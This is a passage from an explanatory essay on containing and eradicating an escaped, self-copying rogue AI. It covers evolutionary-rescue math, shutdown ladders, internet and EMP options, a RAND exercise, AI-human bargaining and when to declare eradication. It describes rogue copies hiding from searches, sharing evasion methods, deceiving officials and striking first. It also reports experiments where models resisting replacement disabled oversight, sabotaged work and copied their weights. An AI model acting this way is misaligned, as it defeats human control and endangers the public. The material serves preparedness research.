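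Those differences are large, but the men weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The researchers drew the comparison group from the medical records of men who had chosen standard treatment. When the trial had reported on only 11 patients, Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected that it hadn't reported several blood measures that predict how well patients do on abiraterone. A table in the 2022 paper shows that the groups were similar in age, PSA and the spread of the cancer, but it doesn't include the measures Mistry named.

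Doctors had also tested on-and-off hormone treatment in a randomised trial, at an earlier stage of the disease, and it was no better than continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trial's design, because patients first had eight months of continuous treatment, which in simulations killed nearly all the susceptible cells. That explanation is reasonable, but a randomised trial of adaptive therapy itself would be far more convincing. One such trial, in Australia and New Zealand, has a recruitment target of 84 patients and is now in follow-up, according to *ANZadapt*, a page from ANZUP, the group that runs it.

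### The case for hitting hard

The theory of evolutionary rescue gives the opposite advice, at least when resistance has not yet appeared. It describes how a population that is dying out can be saved by a new variant. In 1995 Gomulkiewicz and Holt modelled the race between adaptation and extinction without allowing for the bad luck that often kills off a rare variant. Orr and Unckless added luck in 2008, and extended their results in Orr and Unckless (2014), *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*. Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, write the chance of rescue in a form equivalent to

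P = 1 − exp[−π × (pN + Nu/δ)]

Here N is the size of the population when the attack starts, and δ is the fraction by which it shrinks each generation. p is the fraction of the population that can already withstand the attack, and u is the chance that a new member is a variant that can withstand it. π is the chance that one such variant founds a lasting line, and it corresponds to 1 − d/b in the branching process.

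The term pN is the number of resistant members at the start, and Nu/δ is the number expected to arise during the decline, found by adding Nu in the first generation, N(1 − δ)u in the next, and so on. The population dies out only if every one of these resistant lines fails, which has a probability of about exp(−π(pN + Nu/δ)).

Suppose a rogue population has 100,000 copies, one new copy in a million can withstand the attack, and π is 10%. These values are invented.

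| Decline per generation | New resistant copies expected | Chance of rescue if none are resistant at the start | Chance of rescue if 20 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 2% | 87% |

If no copy is resistant at the start, a faster attack helps greatly because a population that dies quickly makes fewer new variants. Attacking early also helps, since with 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, the 10% chance in the middle row would fall to 1%. But if 20 resistant copies already exist, they survive however fast the others disappear, so a faster attack helps little unless it also harms them.

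However, Tanaka and Wahl found that a very small population can sometimes survive better than a medium-sized one, because by chance it may already consist mostly of the resistant variant. The equivalent for AI would be a handful of leaked copies that all happened to be on neglected devices.

A campaign that is going to fail can look successful for a long time. Suppose the 100,000 copies include one or two resistant ones, whose numbers grow by 5% a generation while the rest shrink by 10%. By Orr and Unckless's method, a population that recovers first falls for about 66 generations on average, to around 400 copies. At that point officials would have seen the population drop by 99.6%, but two-thirds of the remaining copies would be resistant.

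The rescue formula leaves out competition, so it can't show when killing the susceptible copies helps the resistant ones. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) models both mutation and competition. A higher drug dose reduces the supply of resistant mutants, but it also kills their competitors, which gives any mutants that do appear more room to grow. At a high enough dose, even the resistant microbes die. The risk of resistance therefore rises with the dose at first and then falls, and many laboratory studies have found the same pattern.

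Doctors can only use doses between the smallest that works and the largest the patient can tolerate. As the dose increases, the risk of resistance rises to a single peak and then falls, so the best dose is at one end of that range. Two simulations differed only in how well the resistant strain withstood the drug. The largest tolerable dose was best if it could suppress that strain; otherwise, the smallest effective dose was best. In the latter case, high doses caused fewer outbreaks of resistance, but the outbreaks were much larger.

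In a campaign against a rogue AI, the dose would be roughly how much of the world's computing the authorities were willing to search or switch off, and the damage to everyone else would limit it. If even the most drastic shutdown people would accept couldn't reach the hidden copies, escalating to it from a milder one might not help.

### Striking twice

Some copies may survive one kind of attack but not another. This is the idea behind extinction therapy, which Gatenby, Zhang and Brown proposed for cancer in 2019. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a review for doctors, describes it as a first treatment that shrinks the tumour and makes it less diverse, followed by a different treatment while few cells remain. The therapy is modelled on how people have driven animals extinct. According to *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, habitat loss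 or new predators typically reduce a large population to small, scattered groups, which are then wiped out by misfortunes that the larger population could have survived.

*Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* reports simulations in which the timing of the second strike made a marked difference to whether the tumour died out. If doctors switch to the second drug too early, cells that can resist it may still be present. If they switch too late, the tumour has grown back and produced new resistant cells. An earlier version of the paper describes simulated patients for whom switching when the tumour was smallest worked badly. Waiting slightly longer worked much better, because the first drug had time to eliminate the cell lines that could have resisted the second. Giving the treatments one after the other also worked better than giving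 them together when resistance to one brought some resistance to the other.

Childhood leukaemia is the most encouraging real case. Doctors treat it with a series of drug combinations, changing them before resistance can develop. *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* reports that the share of patients with long-term remission or a cure rose from under 10% in 1962–1966 to over 90% in 2000–2017. New drugs also arrived in those decades, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from changing combinations. But repeated, varied treatments can evidently remove the last cancer cells from most patients, which adaptive therapy doesn't attempt.

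A second strike against a rogue AI would likewise have to differ from the first. In the example that opened this section, repeating the server purge removed 29% of the survivors. A software update that disabled 95% of the 80 copies on home devices would leave about four.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Nobody has tested competitive release on self-copying AI, so any lessons for AI rest on reasoning about how software spreads. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, name three conditions for adaptive therapy to work. First, there must already be resistant cells that the strongest treatment can't eliminate. Second, susceptible cells must compete with them, and ideally resistance should put cells at a disadvantage when there is no treatment. Third, any tolerance that treatment causes in the susceptible cells must wear off quickly.

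A rogue AI population could easily meet the condition about resistance, because some copies may be on offline disks or in countries that refuse to help. But adaptive therapy deliberately leaves susceptible cells alive, whereas police containing a rogue AI would normally remove every copy they could find. The results in prostate cancer would therefore support containment only if the police left the easily found copies running to crowd out the others.

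Rogue copies would compete when usable machines were scarce. In a population like the Mozi botnet, which seems to have nearly run out of new targets, clearing a device might make room for a better-hidden copy. A few hundred copies with millions of insecure devices to choose from would hardly compete, much like the bacteria in Hansen and colleagues' sparser vials, so an early purge would give the survivors little extra room.

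After removing a rogue copy, defenders can also patch or unplug the device so that no other copy can use it. Doctors lack this option, because a drug that kills a parasite leaves blood cells for its rivals to infect. Competitive release is therefore mainly a danger when a campaign cleans machines but leaves them as vulnerable as before.

Copies might also help each other, as they do in Crawley and Tanaka's model. If the hidden copies need the others' help to break into computers, removing the others weakens the hidden ones, which is the opposite of competitive release. But some copies could hinder others even if they don't use the same machines. If careless copies attract searches that also threaten careful ones, the careful ones may do better once the careless ones are gone and people stop looking.

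A copy that hides by sending little data and seldom running would probably multiply more slowly. Hansen and colleagues' resistant bacteria likewise grew about a tenth more slowly than the susceptible ones when there was no drug. Suppose ordinary copies have the rates used earlier, with b at 0.2 and d at 0.1 a day, while cautious ones have b at 0.05 and d at 0.02. A cautious copy is slightly more likely to start a lasting line, with a 60% chance instead of 50%. But in the 69 days it takes the ordinary copies to increase a thousandfold, the cautious ones increase only about eightfold. If the difference were permanent, the cautious copies would soon be a small minority whenever the pressure eased.

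Software can change its behaviour much faster than that. A single copy could hide during a search and spread quickly afterwards, accepting the drawbacks of hiding only when it was worthwhile. Defenders then couldn't count on a pause in the campaign to make the population easy to find again.

The biggest difference from tumours is that AI agents can learn. A resistant cancer cell can't teach susceptible ones how it survived, but an AI copy could write down how it survived and send that to all the others. Zhou and Freeman's small model and OpenAI's agents have already passed on discoveries in writing. Bacteria similarly pass resistance genes to one another, but a written note could reach thousands of AI copies in seconds.

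If copies shared ways to resist removal, they could quickly undo the benefits of a fast attack. In the rescue example, a single resistant copy has a 10% chance of founding a lasting line. If it first taught its method to 1,000 others, at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. Sharing would also make it a very bad idea to spare the easily found copies, because they could learn to hide, and a larger population would try more tricks. *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025) lists similar risks of letting a tumour regrow, including more mutations and new metastases.

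Surviving copies learn very little from a copy that disappears before it can report how searchers found it. The channel that copies use to share such reports also gives defenders something to cut, watch or fill with false advice. And if every copy adopts the same trick, a method that defeats it will work on all of them.

Researchers could partly test whether survivors are harder to remove by letting a population of AI copies spread on an isolated network, purging it, letting the survivors regrow, and purging it again with the same tools. If the tools removed a smaller share than they did from a fresh population of the same size, that would show the survivors had inherited or learned some resistance. Blocking communication between the copies in half the trials would help separate learning from selection.

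### When to contain and when to attack

Leaving easily found rogue copies running to hold back hidden ones makes sense only if the hidden copies are already beyond reach, the two groups compete for scarce machines, and the easily found copies do little harm and can't learn to hide. A capable AI population is unlikely to meet all of these conditions. A simple worm like Mozi might, since its copies don't learn and people already tolerate them.

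A fast attack is most likely to work when there are few copies, none is yet resistant, and defenders have a different method ready for the survivors. These conditions could hold in the first days after a secret model leaks. If no available method can remove some of the copies, permanent suppression is the better choice, and it should include removing the easily found copies and securing the machines they used. The worst option is probably a slow campaign that uses a single method against a large population of copies that can communicate, because it gives them time and practice at evading it.

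Officials with only one method ready would have to decide whether to use it at once or wait for a second. In the rescue example with a 10% decline per generation, letting the population double from 100,000 to 200,000 copies before attacking raises the chance of rescue from about 10% to 18%. At the copying and removal rates used earlier, a population doubles in about a week. A week's delay could be worthwhile if it produced a second method that caught most of the survivors, but a delay of several months would not be.

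## What would an all-out campaign against a rogue AI involve, and how could it go wrong?

An all-out campaign against a rogue AI would probably begin with small steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords, and escalate if those failed. The most drastic steps researchers have studied include shutting down the internet and exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Neither is likely to remove every copy, and either could do more harm than the AI.

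Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". A campaign makes sense only for the first group, but officials in the middle of an incident might not know which group they were in. For the second group, the useful work has to happen beforehand, to make regaining control possible, even if very difficult. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permit, and power stations could have manual shutdown switches that no hacker can bypass.

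Gruetzemacher also sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most about one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict networks, cloud services or robots more widely. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and would probably disrupt food, water or medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measures would. Officials would have to estimate what the AI was likely to do next, because if they counted only the damage already done, they would act far too late against an AI that spread quietly.

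### Passwords, patches and power

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the options for US authorities as a ladder.

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Its developer, or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
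| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut it off | Network companies, data-centre operator | One missed connection is enough to keep it online, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
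| 6. Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In one hypothetical scenario, a medium-sized company licenses a leading model and adapts it for hacking work. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself while feeding the company false logs. The model's developer can't stop it because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

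Cancelling an AI's stolen credentials takes little effort, but investigators would have to cancel nearly all of them. If they cancelled 990 of 1,000 stolen passwords, the AI could use the other ten to create more accounts. Cancellation would work best against a rogue harness that calls a model on its developer's servers, because the developer could cut off every account making those calls. It would do little against a copy running its own weights on a hijacked computer.

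Patching helps even when nobody knows where the copies are, since it closes security holes on machines that the AI hasn't reached yet. Governments could also monitor shipments of advanced AI chips and require the chips to report their location, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to get enough computing power for serious research. Chip tracking is therefore a promising way to contain a population, but a poor way to eradicate one because it would miss hijacked TV boxes, which are too slow for such research but could still keep a population alive.

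All of these measures work better if prepared in advance. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has done much of the published work on what to do after an AI escapes. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers have rapid and flexible containment measures ready, and that governments help protect model weights from theft.

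Cutting the electricity would be difficult and might not stop every copy. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it quickly within the law. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Most homes don't have it, so a regional blackout could stop the copies on TV boxes, along with people's heating and medical equipment, while the copies in a data centre kept running. The boxes could start running the AI again when the power came back.

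Colgan and colleagues think a power cut could be useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials have located. They warn that it is unlikely to work if the AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order. They have the least hope of it working against a population that already copies itself between homes and countries.

Politicians have mostly discussed whether to have an AI "kill switch". In September 2026 President Trump hinted at one, saying that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The British government rejected calls for one that month (Hale 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out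 that decision.

### Shutting down the internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer chose three options that might have global reach. The first, shutting down the internet, would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate.

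The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the few large networks at its core all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of the companies that run these core networks are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Other networks would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A clever AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks and machines that it controlled.

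Another target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easier approach. If the servers were shut down, many computers would still have their own copies of the records, but most lookups would fail after about a day. People would then lose access to most websites, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Devices in the Mozi botnet already keep lists of one another's addresses.

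Governments could also try to cut the internet's physical connections. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. But private links and satellites would still carry some data, and an AI doesn't need a fast connection to copy itself. Even over a very slow connection of one megabit a second, it could send a five-gigabyte model in about 11 hours.

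Industrial control systems, banks, emergency services and armed forces all depend on the internet, so shutting it down would do enormous damage. Vermeer judges that attacking routing or domain names might be feasible, at least temporarily, but that physically disconnecting everything is not. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine, and organise that work without the internet.

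### Nuclear explosions high above the Earth

The second option is to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires below. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna could pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin some small components, and longer cables pick up more.

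The electromagnetic pulse from a single high-altitude nuclear explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but it is weak over most of that area. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, would get more than 75% of the peak strength. Vermeer calculates that covering the mainland United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. By the same arithmetic, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long.

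Many computers would survive an electromagnetic pulse. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and modern electronics have some protection against static electricity, so data centres might be among the harder targets. A copy of the AI on a disk in a drawer could easily survive too, because the disk has no long cables attached. The power grid is much more exposed because of its long lines. The attack might cut off people's electricity while the AI still had shielded machines and backups to restart from.

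Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer says the attack would make sense only if four conditions were met: it disabled enough of the AI's hardware, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the attack harmed the AI more than humanity, and nobody responded with a massive nuclear strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would be met, and concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew which data centres to hit, they could cut the power to those instead.

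### Software that hunts the AI

Vermeer's third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software, in one of two ways. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power so the rogue AI couldn't use it. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue copies.

Vermin would work by competing with the AI for machines, so they would do little against a small population with plenty of machines to choose from. To leave it nowhere to run, they would have to fill almost every insecure device on the internet, which would also harm the owners of those devices.

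A hunter could be more selective. It would also have more computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal from scattered devices. But Vermeer points out that a hunter independent enough to outwit the rogue AI may be too independent to control, and that restricting it enough to keep control may make it too weak. Vermeer considers software more likely to succeed than the other options, though it is still highly speculative.

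Gruetzemacher thinks hunters would be more useful after officials have contained the AI by cutting networks or power, because those measures act faster. Vermeer suggests almost the reverse order, with hunters first, then internet restrictions to stop the AI from spreading again, and nuclear pulses only if everything else fails. Vermeer's order is more practical for software that travels over the internet, because hunters can't reach a machine that officials have already disconnected unless someone carries them there.

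Gruetzemacher and Vermeer agree that existing measures are inadequate, but their agreement isn't fully independent, since Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper. Vermeer deliberately left out many local measures. Vermeer's paper is a strong argument against relying on a last-minute American response, but a weaker one against a campaign that many countries had prepared together. Vermeer expects such preparation to create better options.

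### What participants did in an exercise

RAND also asked people to make these decisions in an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which it ran four times from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The 50 participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. Of these, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

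In the first half, a cyberattack turned vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems against the public. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they didn't communicate.

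The players first got stuck on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict, perhaps over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, but they found some measures that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off selectively. Lacking a better guide, they started from the government's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. All four also wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone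 and computer networks they would need to coordinate a response.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, largely because the scenario had already let the AI spread so far. A two-hour discussion can't test whether a countermeasure would work, so the exercise is better evidence about preparation. The players asked for lists, plans, backup systems and a private channel to China. A government could arrange all of these in advance at modest cost compared with the damage of a shutdown.

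### Switching off the defenders

A shutdown can hinder the people and disable the machines fighting the AI. In the Washington exercise, the players switched off AIs that might have competed with the rogue one. Shutting down the internet would also stop the software updates that can clean millions of devices at once, and it would make copies much harder for investigators to trace.

Suppose that, as before, each copy in the branching process makes 0.2 new ones a day and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.1 a day. A shutdown cuts both rates to a tenth, because the defenders rely on the same network as the copies. The ratio between the rates is still two to one, so a single survivor still has a 50% chance of founding a lasting population. That population would take about 69 days to double instead of seven, giving the defenders more time.

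If the defenders could keep removing copies at the old rate during the shutdown, perhaps by sending technicians from door to door, every line of copies would die out. But 1,000 copies would take about three months on average to disappear, and people would have no internet during that time. These rates are invented, but the example suggests that officials should ask how a shutdown would affect removal as well as copying.

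Even a much smaller shutdown could be disruptive. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that turning off AI could disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for it. Gruetzemacher argues more broadly for preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power. If people could get through a shutdown without catastrophe, leaders would be more willing to order one while it could still help. These preparations would also help in other disasters, so they are worth having even if no AI ever escapes.

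### When the hunters do the damage

Well-intentioned software that spreads by itself has caused trouble before. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Within days somebody released another worm, Welchia, which broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author programmed it to remove itself in 2004, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, infected cash machines at two banks, and helped knock out a US State Department system for screening visa applicants.

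An official hunter program would have better testing and legal oversight, as the FBI's removal of PlugX did. But the FBI sent a fixed command to malware that couldn't adapt. A hunter chasing an adaptable AI would have to change its methods as it went, and nobody could test in advance everything it might do on a hospital's computers.

The hunters would also have to stop when the job was done. If officials released a million of them and later sent a recall order that worked on 99.999%, ten would be left. If those ten still copied themselves twice as fast as people removed them, they would almost certainly establish a lasting population. Defenders would know the hunters' code and could probably remove them faster than that, but it would be safer to use hunters that can't copy themselves without fresh permission.

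The rogue AI might also capture a hunter. That would give it software that is very good at breaking into computers, and perhaps also better weights than its own and passwords for sensitive systems. Vermeer notes that the rogue AI could use a kill switch built into digital vermin to turn them off. Players in the RAND exercise had similar security concerns about shutdown switches for robots and other networked machines, as well as civil rights concerns. A hacker who gained control of such a switch could turn off the machines that people needed most.

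### Losing public consent

A long campaign needs the public to put up with disruption that would be much easier to see than the AI. Gruetzemacher expects that a rogue AI contained by disconnecting networks would keep quiet, and that people would be very tempted to reconnect the networks. If they reconnected too early and the AI spread again, officials would have to ask people who had already suffered through one failed shutdown to accept another.

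Two of the RAND groups discussed how the public would react and what to ask of it. Some players wanted civilians to help, even by destroying machines that the AI might control. Others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need a clear message whatever it decided.

A capable AI could also influence public opinion directly. Colgan and colleagues warn that it might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or falsify the evidence so that nothing seemed wrong. It could use the same methods to spread doubts about a campaign that was already hurting people. A false alarm would also damage public support. If a government blacked out a region to stop a rogue AI that turned out not to exist, people might refuse to cooperate when a real one appeared.

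None of these studies measured how long people would tolerate a shutdown. Public support might last for months if the AI had killed people and the government could show progress. It would probably be weakest near the end of the campaign, when the AI seemed to be gone and officials were still searching for the last few copies.

### Giving the AI a reason to strike first

An AI that expects people to destroy it may try to stop them. Threats of further punishment can't deter it, because it already expects the worst. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) builds on an older puzzle about war between countries to argue that people and AIs could be drawn into a war neither side wants.

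James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because wars are costly, there should be some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fight anyway is the commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain later. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this problem is particularly serious when power is shifting quickly.

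Suppose people and a rogue AI are in conflict over something worth 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. If they fought today, people would have a 90% chance of winning. On average, people would gain 80 units from the fight (90 minus 10) and the AI would gain nothing (10 minus 10). Both sides would therefore do better with a permanent deal that gave people 85 units and the AI 15.

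But suppose the AI is growing and would later have a 50% chance of winning. It could then expect 40 units from a fight, so it would no longer settle for 15, and people could keep at most 60. Attacking today would get them 80. People who foresaw this would attack, even though the permanent deal would have been better for both sides. Peace breaks down here because the 40-unit shift in power is larger than the 20-unit total cost of fighting. If the AI's chance of winning would rise only to 25%, it could demand no more than 15 later, and the deal would hold.

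A rogue AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to hide until people can no longer defeat it. But if it expects to fall behind, perhaps because its weights are old and the defenders' AIs keep improving, it has a reason to strike while it still has a chance. Gruetzemacher suggests that AIs may take big risks if they know they will soon be replaced. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that flees because it can't be sure its successor would share its goals.

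Current systems have shown some of this behaviour. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that their developers would replace them with models that had different goals. Some introduced deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their oversight mechanisms, or copied what they believed were their own weights to another server. This is evidence that the prospect of replacement can provoke resistance, though the researchers had set up the situations to test for it.

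Salib and Goldstein describe the conflict as a game in which each side can either attack the other, meaning try to disable it permanently, or leave it alone. In each cell of the table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

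Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on their order, particularly on the assumption that a surprise attack is better for the attacker than peace.

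Salib and Goldstein doubt that promising not to delete AIs would prevent conflict by itself. People would be giving something up and getting little back, so they would be tempted to break the promise later, and the AI would expect them to. The arrangement is also fragile. With the payoffs above, people could exploit an AI without deleting it, leaving it with 1,500 and themselves with 3,500, and the AI would do better to obey than to fight. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of the 3,999 would satisfy both sides, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people would need more than 3,000.

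One proposal is to give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI might, for example, develop a medical treatment in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, but if one side broke a peace treaty by destroying the other, nobody would be left to enforce it. Both sides would also lose future deals by attacking. Suppose trade added 100 units a year to what each side gained from peace. If they valued later gains as much as early ones, more than 20 years of peace would be worth more than the 5,000 units from a surprise attack.

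Trade wouldn't remove the danger completely, because in this simple version a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. The AI and its opponents would need some reason to trust each other before they started trading, and a campaign to destroy every copy of the AI would give it good reason to distrust them.

There are also strong objections to bargaining with a rogue AI. The commitment problem applies to the AI's promises too, since it might stop trading and take the whole economy if it became powerful enough. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain from trading with them, by leaving them some work and concentrating on what it did best. But this shows only that the AI would gain more from trade than from having nothing to do with people. It might gain even more by taking their land and power stations. Salib and Goldstein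 accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humanity and face no risk in attacking it.

Some AIs may also have no goals that a bargain could satisfy. A simple worm can't negotiate. An AI whose only aim was to make as many copies of itself as possible would compete with people for every computer, and any machine it gave up would be a loss to it. An AI instructed to cause destruction would have nothing to gain from peace.

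It is also unclear who could make a deal on behalf of a scattered population. Salib and Goldstein treat the AI as a single player. That is reasonable if its copies share goals and can coordinate, but copies with different instructions might not. If 999 of 1,000 copies accepted an offer, the last one could still rebuild the population. Rewarding escaped AIs might also encourage others to escape, much as paying ransoms encourages kidnapping.

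A government could make a more limited offer to store, rather than delete, any copy that surrendered and revealed where others were. Storing the weights would cost almost nothing, and the information could be valuable even if only a few copies accepted. But the AI would not be eradicated while stored copies existed, and someone might steal or restart them. The AI would also have to believe that people would keep their promise once they no longer needed its help.

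## How would anyone know that the last copy was gone?

Officials have to infer from failed searches that a rogue AI population is gone, and a failed search is weak evidence when only a few copies could be left. Suppose searchers have a 1% chance of finding any given copy in a month, independently of the others. If 100 copies are running, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one, so finding none is fairly good evidence that there aren't that many. If only one copy is running, they have a 1% chance of finding it, so finding none is almost no evidence that it's gone.

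### What a quiet year shows

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a quiet period should reassure people. Let p be the probability that there are survivors when the quiet period begins. Let d be the chance that searchers would detect survivors in any one month if there were any. (Here d is a chance of detection, not the removal rate in the branching process.)

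Survivors stay unseen for n months only if searchers miss them every time, which has probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The probability that survivors exist and nobody sees them is therefore p(1 − d)ⁿ. If there are no survivors, and no false alarms, the silence is certain, so that case has probability 1 − p. The probability of survivors after n quiet months is the first case's share of the total:

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p]

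Suppose p, the initial probability that copies survive, is 0.5. If d, the chance of detecting survivors in any given month, is 0.2, then 0.8¹² is about 0.069, and a year without a detection cuts the probability of survivors to 0.069/1.069, or about 6%. If d is 0.01, then 0.99¹² is about 0.886, and the probability only falls to 0.886/1.886, or about 47%.

| Monthly chance of detection | After 1 quiet year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to get below 5% |
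|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.03% | 14 months |
| 7% | 30% | 15% | 7% | 41 months |
| 1% | 47% | 44% | 41% | Over 24 years |

### When the target hides

Officials could estimate d, the chance of detecting a copy, from the copies already caught, or by planting harmless test copies and counting how many the searchers found. Either estimate would probably be too high, because the copies that are easiest to find get caught first and a real survivor might change its behaviour when people look for it. RAND warns that models may operate differently in tests than in use.

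Suppose officials think d is equally likely to be 0.2, if survivors behave as before, or 0.01, if they have learned to hide. The chance that survivors would go undetected for a year is 0.069 in the first case and 0.886 in the second. The correct method is to average these two chances, which gives a 32% probability of survivors after a quiet year. Putting the average d, about 0.1, into the formula instead gives 21%, which is too low. A quiet year is also evidence about d. If there are survivors after such a year, there is a 93% chance that they have learned to hide, so another year of the same searches would achieve much less than the first.

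A complete blind spot is even worse. Suppose that if any copies survive, there is a 10% chance they are all somewhere searchers can't look, such as a country that refuses to cooperate. Then the probability that any copies survive never drops below about 9%, no matter how long searchers go without finding one.

### Polio's three-year rule

Polio officials have a similar problem, because so few infections cause paralysis. Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated how long the virus could spread unseen among 200,000 people. After two years without a paralytic case, the probability of silent infections could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to be 95% certain the virus was gone, and even after five years a 0.1% to 1% chance of silent infections could remain.

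The commission that certifies polio eradication used this result when it set its rule of three years without a case. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simulation assumed health workers would report every paralytic case, but this assumption failed in Nigeria.

By March 2015, Nigeria had gone eight months without a case of wild polio. In *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, Famulare (2015) estimated an 84% chance that the main remaining strain was gone, and predicted that if it wasn't, a new case would almost certainly appear by the end of the year. The WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries that September, and the year ended without a new case. On 5 August 2016, the CDC published a report on a different poliovirus in Nigeria, *Environmental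 Isolation of Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus After Interruption of Wild Poliovirus Transmission*. Five days later, Nigeria reported that wild polio had paralysed two children in the north-eastern state of Borno, and two more cases followed in September.

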